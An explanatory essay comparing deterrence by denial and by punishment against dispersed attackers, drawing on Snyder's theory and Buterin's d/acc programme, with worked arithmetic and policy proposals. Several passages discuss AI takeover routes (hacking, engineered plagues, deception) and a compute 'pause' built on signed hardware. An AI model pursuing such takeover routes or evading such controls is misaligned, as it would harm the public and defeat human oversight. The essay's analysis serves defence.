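# Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment against many dispersed attackers

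## Two ways to discourage an attack

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by persuading them that it will not be worth the trouble. Scholars of international relations have studied it since the 1940s, as Sin (2024) recounts in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, and much of its vocabulary comes from the Cold War. That vocabulary distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, as a locked door does, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, such as a prison sentence. *Grand Strategy* (2025), a paper from the American foreign-policy think tank Defense Priorities, still names these as the two main types.

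Strategists developed the ideas of deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment for governments facing other governments. Many more people can attack a hospital's computers, and their number grows as the tools get cheaper. People disagree about which method still discourages attackers in those conditions. Supporters of defensive accelerationism, for example, who want to speed up technologies that protect without concentrating power, favour denial. Much of the disagreement is about how each method affects an attacker's reasoning.

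### Snyder's distinction

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in his 1959 research monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, made the distinction part of a larger theory that combined deterrence and defence. Torsvoll (2017), in a review also titled *Deterrence and Defense*, credits him with being the first to observe it. For Snyder, punishment meant threatening an opponent with unacceptable damage in response to an unwanted act, and nuclear weapons were the clearest example. Denial meant convincing the opponent that he could not, or probably would not, achieve his aim, for instance by stationing troops where they would make conquest difficult.

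Cold War Europe relied on both denial and punishment, in changing proportions. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, describes how the United States announced a strategy of "massive retaliation" in January 1954, in which the threat of nuclear punishment would make up for ground forces much weaker than the Soviet ones. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, Europeans began to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. In 1967 NATO adopted a "flexible response", which relied more on conventional defence.

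Snyder's 1959 comparison, as Yamashita tabulates it, explains that doubt. The damage threatened by punishment is heavy, but the attacker may well think it will never come, because a nuclear reply invites another in return. The damage threatened by denial is lighter, but it is very likely and easier for the attacker to calculate. The same contrast holds when the attackers are individuals rather than superpowers, though the reason for the doubt changes. A government can prosecute a hacker without fearing a counter-strike, but the hacker hopes nobody will find out who he is.

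The line between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp, as Snyder recognized. An attacker whose soldiers die in a failed assault has suffered a loss even if nobody retaliates afterwards. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) makes this its central point, arguing that denial also depends on fear, but fear of losses that the defender inflicts during the attack and at the place where it happens.

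Snyder also separated deterrence, which acts on an opponent's intentions, from defence, which reduces the opponent's ability to do harm. The distinction matters more when there are many attackers. A country may be able to repel an invasion without being able to devastate the invader's homeland, or the reverse, so each military force has to be judged on both deterrence and defence. In Torsvoll's summary, Snyder considered a mix of forces good if it kept the cost of preparing plus the expected damage from an attack (its probability multiplied by the damage it would do) as low as possible. A strong defence can reduce both the probability and the damage, while the threat of punishment reduces only the probability. If the attack comes anyway, the defence still limits the harm, but the threat gives no protection. Carrying it out does not undo the damage, though it may discourage the next attacker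 or put this one in prison.

Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, list this as an advantage of denial and add that a defender can show its defences in exercises and demonstrations, whereas its willingness to punish is hard to prove before an attack. This second argument fits armies better than computer security, where a detailed demonstration of the defences may help the intruder.

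### The attacker's sum

Snyder's distinction is easy to express as a formula. In Schaub (2009), the attacker compares the expected values of complying and defying. A threat of denial reduces the benefits of defiance, and a threat of punishment raises its costs. In Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019), the attacker does not attack if the probability of winning times the benefit of winning, minus the cost of fighting, is less than the value of the status quo.

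For attackers who are individuals it helps to split Nakao's cost into what the attempt itself takes and what may come afterwards, and to set the value of staying at home at zero. The person then attacks if

pB − c − qS > 0

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B the benefit to the attacker if it does, c the cost of trying (money, time, skill, nerve), q the chance of being punished and S the severity of the punishment. Denial lowers p, or sometimes B. Punishment raises q or S.

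Suppose, in invented units, that a successful attack is worth 1,000 to the attacker, the chance of success is 3%, trying costs 20 and punishment would cost 50. With no risk of punishment, the attack brings in 30 on average, for a gain of 10 after the cost of trying. The defender can remove that gain by cutting the chance of success to 2%, which lowers the average return to 20. Alternatively, the state can remove it by raising the chance of punishment to 20%, which adds an average cost of 10. Combining a 2.5% chance of success with a 10% chance of punishment also reduces the gain to zero.

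Cutting p from 3% to 2% means stopping a third of the attacks that would have succeeded, and raising q to 20% means catching and punishing one attacker in five. Which is harder depends on the kind of attack and on how many people attempt it, so denial isn't necessarily easier even though a one-point cut in p deters as much as a twenty-point rise in q.

The formula above also assumes that an attacker can succeed, enjoy the benefit and still go to prison. Yamashita quotes an older version by the political scientist Alexander George, in which the aggressor gets the benefit only if there is no retaliation. In George's version, deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) is greater than (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C is the aggressor's cost, R is the damage he risks and B is the benefit. This is probably closer to the case of a thief, because the police may recover the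 money. It fits less well when the attacker's aim was destruction, because an arrest doesn't undo the damage.

Both kinds of deterrence depend on what attackers believe about their chances of failing or being punished, so a defence that nobody has noticed blocks attacks without discouraging them.

### From a few known states to many unknown people

Nakao models the theory's original case, in which a defender faces a single aggressor. The defender divides a fixed budget between denial and punishment, and the aggressor then decides whether to fight. Punishment harms the aggressor in proportion to what the defender spends on it. Spending on denial improves the defender's chance of winning, but fighting disproportionately favours the stronger side, so a small defence helps very little. With Nakao's illustrative settings, a defender with half the aggressor's forces wins one time in nine, and one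 with equal forces wins half the time. A weak defender, such as North Korea in Nakao's example, therefore does best to spend its whole budget on punishment. An evenly matched defender does best to spend it all on denial, and a dominant one to spend on both.

Nakao warns that the model has only two parties and does not extend easily to more. It has a more basic problem with diffuse attackers, meaning many independent people or small groups who are able to attack and most of whom the defender does not know in advance. A state is many times stronger than any one of them, so relative strength hardly matters, and the state's main difficulty is identifying them.

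A deterrent threat has to be directed at someone, and during the Cold War that was Moscow. When scholars began to apply deterrence to terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, some proposed threatening a group's sponsor, which Sin calls triangular or indirect deterrence. The United States, for example, tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for an attack by Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon, and expects Iran to restrain the group. This requires a sponsor with something to lose. A person working alone has no sponsor, and the authorities may first hear of him through the attack, so he can be reached only by a threat made to everybody, as in criminal law.

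The strength of such a general threat depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack well enough to act on it. A state cannot punish people it has not identified, so q cannot exceed the share of attacks that are attributed. If investigators trace one attack in four and half of those cases end in punishment, q is 12.5%. In the example above, that subtracts 6.25 from a gain of 10, so attacking is still worthwhile. Zilincik and Sweijs list poor transparency, which hinders attribution, among the present-day conditions that strain deterrence by punishment but not deterrence by denial. A patched computer, for example, blocks an intruder even if nobody can identify him.

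The state can also try to make up for a low q with a high S. Criminologists call q the certainty of punishment and S its severity. In the formula the two trade off exactly, so a 2% chance of losing 500 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 50. Whether real people treat these risks as equal has to be tested. Certainty also falls as attackers multiply, because a state can investigate and punish only so many people in a year. Beyond some number of attacks, called a tipping point, punishment becomes so unlikely that attacking becomes worthwhile.

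A government that faces one rival can study that rival's motives. With thousands of unknown attackers, B and S differ from person to person, and the defender knows neither. The table starts from the same invented baseline for each attacker and gives the chance of punishment, or the chance of success, at which that attacker would give up.

| Attacker | B | c | S | Gain if nobody punishes (p = 3%) | Stops if q reaches (p = 3%) | Stops if p falls to (q = 0) |
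|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| Cheaper attempt | 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Stronger motive | 2,000 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 1% |
| Stronger motive and cheaper attempt | 2,000 | 5 | 50 | 55 | never | 0.25% |
| Indifferent to punishment | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 10 | never | 2% |

The last row bears on an old argument about whether terrorists can be deterred. *The Global War on Terrorism* (2002), an article in a US military journal, explains that deterrence assumes a target who weighs possible gains and losses. After 2001 many people concluded that terrorists did not. The sceptics reviewed in *Global Counterterrorism* saw violence with no strategic goal, committed by people who lacked the practical worries that had restrained an earlier generation. Wenger and Wilner (2012) set out to challenge that view in *Deterring Terrorism*. One reason to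 think the sceptics overstated it is that a person who is ready to die has an S of about zero but may still care a great deal whether the bomb goes off. A literature review by START, the terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites several cases of terrorist groups that were sensitive to operational risk, and concludes that a group which expects an attack to fail will probably not attempt it.

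The term "undeterrable attacker" should therefore be reserved for someone whom no available threat of failure or punishment would stop from trying. Some people qualify because they want the result so badly that no achievable chance of success, p, is low enough to deter them, and others because they are not calculating at all. A state with one rival can hope that the rival is deterrable, but a state facing many potential attackers cannot count on all of them being so. If 100,000 people hold the means of attack and one in a thousand is undeterrable, the state should expect 100 attempts whatever it threatens. About three of these would succeed at a success rate of 3%, and about two at 2%. Snyder's point about failed deterrence then applies routinely, because deterrence will fail for some people in a population that size.

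The cost of trying, c, gets less attention than motives do, and it may matter more. In the baseline, an attack brings in 30 units on average, and c offsets 20 of them before anyone has defended or threatened anything. For most of history, the difficulty of serious attacks has protected people without any effort on their part. When c drops from 20 to 5, as the second row shows, the required chance of punishment rises from one in five to one in two, and a defender relying on denial has to reduce the success rate to one in two hundred.

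If an attempt takes no money or effort and carries no risk, denial deters nobody unless it is perfect, because any chance of a benefit makes trying worthwhile. The defence still blocks attacks, but attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 30 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also carries a 5% risk of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest over those 30 attempts is 79%. Punishment can therefore still help deter attackers when attempts take little money or effort and each carries only a small risk, provided that the state can trace failed attempts and does so.

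### What counts as denial

Writers on deterrence use "denial" in a narrow sense and a wide one, and some apparent disagreements about whether denial works arise because they mean different things by it. In the narrow sense, which is Snyder's, denial means defeating an attack when it comes. The wide sense also includes withholding the means of attack. *A Strategic Response to Terrorism* extends this to denying terrorists recruits, sanctuary, funding, weapons and training, and in the end even the ability to create fear. Wilner and Wenger, in *Deterrence by Denial*, include resilience, the ability to limit the damage of a successful attack and recover quickly.

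Zilincik and Sweijs sort denial measures by when they take effect. A defender can eliminate the attacker's capabilities before an attack, stop an attack on its way, blunt it on contact, or reduce its effects afterwards. They also object that the label "denial" now covers actions with little in common, and the formula supports this, because the actions change different terms. Defeating an attack lowers p. Making weapons scarce raises c, or lowers p for attackers who have to use worse ones. Resilience lowers B for an attacker who wants to cause damage, but not for a thief who already has the money.

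Some measures that count as denial in the wide sense do not discourage anyone. If the police seize a group's explosives, its members have not changed their minds. Sin notes in a footnote that the actions a state takes to defeat a violent group are not themselves deterrence. Breaking up attackers' preparations, tools or finances before they attack is usually called disruption, and it can work on people whom no threat would move. But disruption needs a target, and no one can freeze a group's bank account without knowing that the group exists. Restricting the sale of a dangerous chemical to everyone requires no such knowledge, so against diffuse attackers it is a very different measure from a raid, even though the wide sense of denial covers both.

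## The case for making attacks fail

In two long essays, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues for relying on defence. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central operator, and Buterin is also suspicious of central operators in matters of safety. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) replies to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which attacked the fear of technology as an ideology of stagnation.

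Buterin agreed with Andreessen about how much good technology had done, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He wanted engineers, funders and governments to favour inventions that help people protect themselves over those that make attacks easier. He named the programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the d can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He acknowledged that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, already had a similar idea called differential technology development. Buterin put more weight on liberal and democratic values, especially on protecting people without giving more power to a central authority. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) defended the programme against its critics and added proposals for regulating AI, some of which rely on penalties.

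### Easy defence and free government

Buterin starts from the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by attackers. When defence is cheap, fewer people die and attackers destroy less. He thinks cheap defence also makes free government easier. In his view, Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons and settle major questions by referendum partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the open Mongolian steppe as the opposite case. People there had to conquer or be conquered, and he thinks such conditions encourage harsh government. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

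These examples illustrate the claim more than they test it, because Buterin leaves out the mountainous countries that had cruel rulers. Mountains protect whoever holds them. He partly concedes the point in *d/acc: one year later*, where he says he wants the Swiss kind of defence and not that of feudal lords in their castles, which protected only the lords. Easy defence therefore favours freedom only if ordinary people have it, which is why Buterin asks for decentralisation as well as defence.

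Buterin applies the same reasoning to individual attackers. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that the more secure the internet is, the less governments need to invade people's privacy and use "shady international diplomatic tactics" to pursue each hacker. He also argues that faster vaccines leave less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and that better tools for blocking abuse reduce conflict over censorship. This is the closest he comes to comparing denial with punishment. He counts the pursuit itself as a harm because it affects innocent people as well as guilty ones. The attacker's formula, pB − c − qS, omits that harm because it includes only the attacker's gains and losses.

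Weak defence can also concentrate power without government help. Buterin gives the example of email, where fighting spam takes so much effort that a few large companies now dominate the service and newcomers who run their own mail servers struggle to get messages delivered. For similar reasons, many websites make visitors log in and block people who hide where they are connecting from.

### Protection that does not depend on who is in charge

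Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He thought enthusiasm for American weapons in 2023, when they were helping Ukraine, depended on the belief that the United States would also use them well in later wars. He is just as wary of central bodies that promise safety, because they may themselves be the source of the danger.

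This distrust applies to punishment, because a state that can trace thousands of anonymous attackers can also trace thousands of anonymous protesters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin described how the Russian authorities let a protest take place, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who came, and knock on their doors days or months later. In the formula, they have raised q by improving attribution, and the method would work on hackers for the same reason. Buterin fears that AI will let officials watch everybody, which they could not do before.

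Buterin's experience advising Gitcoin Grants made him doubt that communities can punish wrongdoers without a powerful centre. The scheme funds projects around Ethereum by adding money from a common pot to individual donations. After complaints about some recipients, he proposed letting people also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on penalties than on rewards, and that this is why even very democratic organisations often leave penalties to a central board. One funding scheme is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the episode helps explain why he focuses on defences.

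Buterin also has some evidence that others share his distrust. He ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI monopolised by a single body or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international organisation. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, objects that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state control, so the result is unsurprising. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, also objects that defensive technology makes people dependent on those who make it, which I think matters more for the programme itself. Anyone may alter an open-source browser in principle, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and time. Outsiders can inspect published code, which most citizens cannot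 do with a police database, but users still have to trust somebody.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts the work into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. He separates cyber defence from information defence by asking whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is an attacker, but they often disagree about what counts as misinformation. The right-hand column of the table restates his examples in terms of the attacker's formula, which he does not use.

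| Kind of defence | Some of Buterin's examples | Main effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, home solar power, local food production | Lowers B for an attacker who wants disruption |
| Biological | Early detection, clean indoor air, fast vaccines | Lowers p and B, because an outbreak spreads less |
| Cyber | Browsers that isolate websites from the rest of the computer, security chips in phones | Lowers p |
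| Information | Reader-written corrections, prediction markets, warnings about scams | Lowers p, because fewer people believe the deception |

His physical defences are mostly forms of resilience. He considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. His programme is therefore denial in the wide sense.

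Buterin's favourite information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to other people's posts without an official deciding what is true. The algorithm estimates how partisan each note and each voter is, and credits a note only for the approval that partisanship does not explain, so that the larger political camp doesn't win simply by having more votes. He admits that notes have often appeared a day late, after most readers had formed an opinion, and that people complain of large numbers of Russian accounts attacking notes.

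Attacks by large numbers of accounts led Buterin to a more exact kind of protection, which limits an attacker's gain for any given number of accounts he controls. Under the original formula of the Gitcoin scheme, for example, two people who colluded and put in a billion dollars could take almost the whole common pot. Buterin's revised formula caps the money that each pair of contributors can attract. An attacker with k identities can then take at most m × k², where m is a constant that depends on the cap.

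The organisers can enforce this limit without knowing who the attacker is, but the limit rises with the square of k, so it protects better against many small attackers than against a few rich ones. Buterin imagines somebody buying identities in a poor village for $35 each. If m were one cent, an attacker with 1,000 identities would spend $35,000 to gain at most $10,000. Buying could become profitable only above 3,500 identities, which would cost $122,500.

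### Why this amounts to a bet on denial

Buterin does not use the word "deterrence" in either essay. The claim that d/acc relies on deterrence by denial is an inference from his proposals, and it fits some of them better than others.

Suppose someone in one country writes a program that breaks into the computers of a clinic in another. To punish him, investigators have to identify him, the clinic's government has to persuade his government to arrest him or hand him over, and a court has to convict him. To make the attack fail, the clinic's software supplier has to repair the flaw and the clinic has to install the repair. The repair stops the author and everyone who copies the program, including people who decide to attack only after the repair is released. Such a repair is a shared defence, meaning a protection that, once built, works against every attacker. It requires no attribution, no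 help from a foreign government and no central enforcer. All of these become harder to obtain as attackers multiply and spread across borders, so denial becomes more appealing as the means of attack become easier to get.

Buterin himself says that artificial plagues worry him partly because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are "unattributable". If so, a defender could work only on p, B and c. Calling them unattributable is probably too strong. Buterin notes in the same passage that anyone can send a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the synthesised material within five days, and a laboratory that ships an order has some record of the customer. But the threat of punishment does not deter an attacker who expects to escape notice, even if that expectation is wrong.

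His best evidence comes from cryptocurrency. Anyone who can break into the owners' wallets can anonymously steal from a pool of hundreds of billions of dollars. Thieves have taken far more than he would like, but most of the money has stayed where it was for over a decade. Since anonymous thieves have little to fear from punishment, good defences are probably what protects it. But cryptocurrency owners bear the whole loss if they are careless. When hackers use a badly protected office computer to attack somebody else, its owner bears very little of the loss and so has less reason to take care.

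The cryptocurrency that thieves have failed to steal is evidence of defence in Snyder's sense, but it does not show that anyone gave up trying. Buterin's argument works even if every attacker keeps trying, provided that they fail. Deterrence would be an extra benefit, and it requires attempts to take money or effort.

He does have ways to make attempts costly. A website that cannot tell real users from fake ones could ask each visitor to show that he holds some cryptocurrency, which makes spam and attacks expensive for people who prefer to stay anonymous. This raises c without any attribution. He also describes a social network that can penalise a user without learning his name. It would use zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove one fact, such as membership of a group, without revealing anything else. This punishment is limited, since the offender can lose at most his standing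 on the network.

### Who pays for the defences

A company that repairs widely used software protects many people who pay it nothing. Economists call such protection a public good, and Nielsen points out that markets have historically supplied too little safety and security for this reason. He says the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He found no explanation in *My techno-optimism* of how to change the market so that defence is profitable.

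In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin conceded that d/acc makes the problem of funding worse, because avoiding central points of control rules out many of the usual ways of making money. He proposed better ways to give money away. The newest, which he calls deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people answer such narrow questions better than they judge a project's value to humanity. AI models fill in the many comparisons that no juror has made, and the final allocation follows the mix of models that best agrees with the jurors. This may divide a budget sensibly, but someone still has to provide the budget, and Buterin does not show that voluntary funding would pay for the defences he lists.

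Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, opened a programme for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's first essay, with an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Nielsen expects it to be very tricky for such funders to decide which technologies are defensive. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Buterin accepts that there will be unclear cases but thinks the principle still holds, much as the principle of freedom does despite arguments about taxes. He is more worried about relabelling. He told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, perhaps a tenth of the response is changed behaviour, and the rest is people redescribing what they were already doing.

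### The short-timelines objection

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said clean air, secure software and fast vaccines would be a fine programme for the next fifty years, but AI may match human abilities within about three years and far exceed them three years after that. They argued that defences would not be ready in time, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technology by passing strong regulations that powerful people will dislike.

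He accepted much of this. His own estimates include five, fifty and five hundred years, and he thinks it is worth working for all of these cases. In *d/acc: one year later* he asked what regulation he would support if AI were dangerous and only about five years away. He was cautious about rules based on present-day technology. A Californian bill, SB-1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a leading model trained for $6 million. He also thought that armed forces were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

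Buterin's first proposal is liability, which lets people who suffer damage sue those responsible. He would begin with the users of AI systems, because they decide what the systems do. User liability is a form of punishment, and it is weak against diffuse attackers because a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thinks people overstate this problem. Most of a developer's customers can pay, so the developer would still want to sell products that do not expose those customers to lawsuits. But he grants that somebody with money must have a reason to take care, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers, who build it. These companies can be found and sued, which gives them a reason to limit what strangers can do with their systems. Such limits restrict the means of attack and do not rely on the attacker's fear of punishment.

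### Penalties that pay for denial

The most original liability proposal concerns the owners and operators of equipment. Buterin suggests that if an AI takes over someone's computers, for instance by hacking them, and uses them to do catastrophic harm, the owner of the computers should be liable. The law would penalise the owner for failing to secure them, even though he was a victim of the initial break-in and neither carried out the attack nor made the AI.

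An example with invented figures shows why this might work. A company could secure its servers for $40,000 a year, which would cut the yearly chance of such a takeover from 1% to 0.2%. A takeover would cost the company $1 million and other people $20 million. If the company bears only its own loss, the protection saves it $8,000 a year on average, so it will not spend the $40,000. If it must pay for everyone's losses, the protection saves it $168,000 a year on average, so it buys it. The servers are then harder for every attacker to take over, known or unknown. The threat of punishment has led to denial, and it has also reduced Nielsen's difficulty by giving the owner a private reason to pay for a public good.

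The rule also requires much less attribution than punishing the attacker does. Investigators need to establish only which machines took part, and a data centre is harder to hide or move than a person. A government can therefore find most owners of large equipment even if it never identifies most attackers.

Liability works less well for small owners. In the same example, an owner who cannot lose more than $3 million saves only $24,000 a year by buying the protection, so he does not buy it. Attackers can then look for the weakest link, the least protected target whose failure harms the whole. Buterin considered other targets of liability because they are more likely to have money, which is true of a data centre but not of a household with an old router. An owner who fears a lawsuit also has a reason to hide a break-in, which would deprive other defenders of a warning. Courts must also be able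 to reach owners in other countries, so liability brings back some of the enforcement problems that make punishment difficult. Buterin says that liability does not solve the problem of armed forces and others who are above the law.

### A pause button for computing

If he became convinced that liability was not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. They would use this ability only if warning signs appeared. One version would build a security chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would stop running unless it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could in practice keep one country's hardware running while the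 rest stopped.

This is denial only in the wide sense, since it withholds a tool from everyone for a while. It also requires central control, which d/acc otherwise tries to avoid. Less than a year earlier, Buterin had warned on 80,000 Hours that many factions would try to seize the machinery for pausing AI. His design limits that danger by treating all machines alike, and he prefers it to plans in which the United States races ahead and then imposes limits on China. But since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could still halt industrial AI computing across the world by refusing to sign. Random inspections, which he suggests as a check on the hardware, would also need governments to admit the inspectors.

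Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". His rule of thumb is that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later. He doesn't derive the five-year figure, but the direction is hard to dispute, and it means that a danger once confined to a few laboratories can later come from a great many people. A pause of one or two years would postpone that change, and he thinks the delay is useful only if people use it to build defences. He matches these defences to the ways an AI might take over the world, with cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against a plague, and information defence against deception.

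### Dangers that defence may not cover

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Buterin about a different problem, raised by the computer scientist Wei Dai. AI may speed up research in every field at once, and if even one field yields a weapon with no good defence against it, strong defences in all the others may not help. Buterin replied that defences elsewhere can compensate for a field that favours attack. Cannon made castles obsolete, but it is unclear whether war as a whole favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. Buterin was more worried about the transition, when rapid jumps in technology upset old assumptions and tempt people to take chances.

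Buterin is most hopeful about software. If attackers and developers all have an AI that finds every flaw, developers can run it before releasing their code, and attackers will find nothing left to exploit. Wiblin answered that nobody can rewrite the human body that way. Buterin said that biology could bring large advances for both defenders and attackers. Much cleaner air would help against almost any airborne disease, but a wholly new pathogen would be much harder to detect than a modified version of a known one.

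His reply about castles assumes that a society survives its losses long enough to adapt. Nielsen doubts that it always will. He worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thinks d/acc is a good start but leaves out the main long-run problem of how to avoid discovering them. That problem matters because he thinks ignorance is probably the only way to govern them.

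The earlier example of 100 undeterrable attackers supports his worry. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Cutting each attacker's chance to 0.1% still leaves an almost 10% chance that at least one succeeds. That would be an excellent result against thefts and break-ins, but the risk would be far too high for a recipe for ruin. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the next decade might show a need to slow down particular fields as well as to build defences, and that nobody should assume in advance whether it will.

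## The case for punishing attackers

A hacker who fails to break into one hospital can move on to the next, having lost only some time if nobody pursues him. Supporters of punishment want him to face a greater loss than that. They also argue that a state can threaten people it has never heard of, and that many attackers depend on others who are easier to find and have more to lose.

### The price of a threat that works

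A lock costs money whether or not a burglar comes, but the threat of prison costs the state most when somebody ignores it, because the state must then pay for an investigation, a trial and a cell. If the threat deters everyone, the state never has to carry it out.

An invented example shows how much the threat of punishment could save. A country has 10,000 clinics, and protecting each one's computers costs 100 units a year, or 1 million in all. A police unit that can trace intruders costs 400,000 a year, and each prosecution adds 20,000. Suppose that 1,000 people want to attack the clinics, but all of them would be deterred if they expected one attacker in five to be prosecuted. If they believe the threat, nobody attacks and the country pays only the 400,000 for the police unit. If none of them believes it and the state carries it out, the state prosecutes 200 people and pays 4.4 million.

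Deterrence by punishment therefore takes few resources only when people already expect punishment, and a state may have to spend heavily to create that expectation. *Deterring Terrorism: It Can Be Done* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) argues that a government should sometimes spend more on catching an attacker than his own case seems to justify, because the arrest also warns others. After the hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, the Italian authorities released the leader of the group responsible. The United States did not stop them because it was unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences. That may have been sensible in a single case, but it also showed other groups that a leader could go free.

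Some people will attack no matter what the state threatens. If ten of the thousand do so and the police catch them all, the total cost is 600,000, still less than the cost of protecting the clinics. But the clinics they attacked will have suffered harm that protection might have prevented. The comparison also depends on each clinic buying its own protection, and one repair to software they all use could cost far less. The threat works only while the number of attackers stays below the tipping point.

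### Threatening people the state has never met

Most diffuse attackers are unknown in advance, but a state can still punish them if investigators can trace them later. In the same way, a law against burglary threatens everyone who might be tempted, and the police need to identify a burglar only after the offence. Trager and Zagorcheva expect the less committed among potential terrorists to hold back as less committed criminals do, "even though the police cannot catch every one".

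Most people who never rob a bank have no wish to, so judging the law by how many people obey it overstates how much the law deters. The threat of punishment matters only for people who are tempted, and criminologists have to measure its effect on them separately.

Anonymity is a more serious problem. Hackers can be harder to trace than burglars because they can attack from abroad, and biological attacks can be harder still. Giordano (2025), in *Bold New Bioweapons*, gives three reasons: people fall ill some time after the release, environmental conditions confuse the evidence, and the culprit can plausibly deny responsibility. He concludes that this uncertainty makes threats of retaliation less credible.

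One reply is that some attackers cannot get what they want while staying anonymous. A group that uses violence to win concessions has to let the government know who is making the demands. A person who only wants to destroy something does not need to reveal who they are, so this reply applies better to organised campaigns than to lone attackers.

Another reply is that attribution can improve. Giordano wants gene sequences designed with AI to carry a cryptographic mark that records their source and purpose, in a worldwide register open to police and health authorities. An attacker could avoid the mark by using tools that do not add it, but he would then have to do more of the work himself or find a supplier willing to break the rules. This would make an attack harder even if nobody caught him.

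### Finding the people with something to lose

Trager and Zagorcheva disagree with sceptics who doubted after 2001 that terrorists could be deterred. They reject the charge that terrorists are irrational, arguing that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that advance them. Deterrence can work without perfect reasoning, as long as costs and benefits sufficiently influence a group's decisions.

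Their main idea is to look beyond the person who carries the bomb, because a large attack also needs people in other roles, and many of them are less committed. The table applies their argument to the main roles.

| Role | What a state can threaten | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Financier | Money, property, freedom | Other governments may want something in return for their help |
| Host, such as an armed group with camps | Its local cause and its funds | It must believe that the state will leave it alone if it complies |
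| Sponsoring state | Aid, trade, its own security | A small attack may not justify heavy retaliation |
| Recruiter or planner | Freedom, while success is still uncertain | Early preparations are hard to detect |
| Operative | The group's political goals | He may expect to die, and retaliation may hit bystanders |

Financiers are the most promising targets because they have assets that a state can seize and are sometimes less fanatical than the others involved. No government can find all of them in advance, but after a large attack investigators can concentrate on one trail of money. A state known for doing this may deter other donors.

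A smaller threat of punishment can also deter a plotter if it reaches him early. Mohammed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September 2001, began planning and recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996. At that stage a plotter does not know whether the plan will ever work. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1,000 to him. At the outset the plan has a 3% chance of success and will take 20 units of effort, so an expected penalty of just over 10 is enough to deter him. On the eve of the attack the chance of success has risen to 60% and he has already made the effort, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 600.

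But early preparations often look innocent. Atta's associates arranged visas and took flying lessons, as many harmless people do. A state that punishes such acts will mostly punish the wrong people, so it needs to look for early steps that have few innocent explanations, such as raising money for a banned group.

Trager and Zagorcheva concede in a footnote that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if it has trouble replacing them, and modern networks often do not. They therefore favour threats against whole classes of people whom the group cannot do without. Such threats do not work against a lone attacker using a tool he found online, because he needs no financier, host or recruiter.

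### Attackers who expect to die

Attackers who are ready to die may still fear for their cause, so Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening the group's political goals. They stress that every threat contains an offer, because a group has no reason to comply unless it expects to be better off. Many groups care most about a local conflict in which a distant power has little at stake, so that power can offer to stay out if the group complies and threaten to join in if it doesn't.

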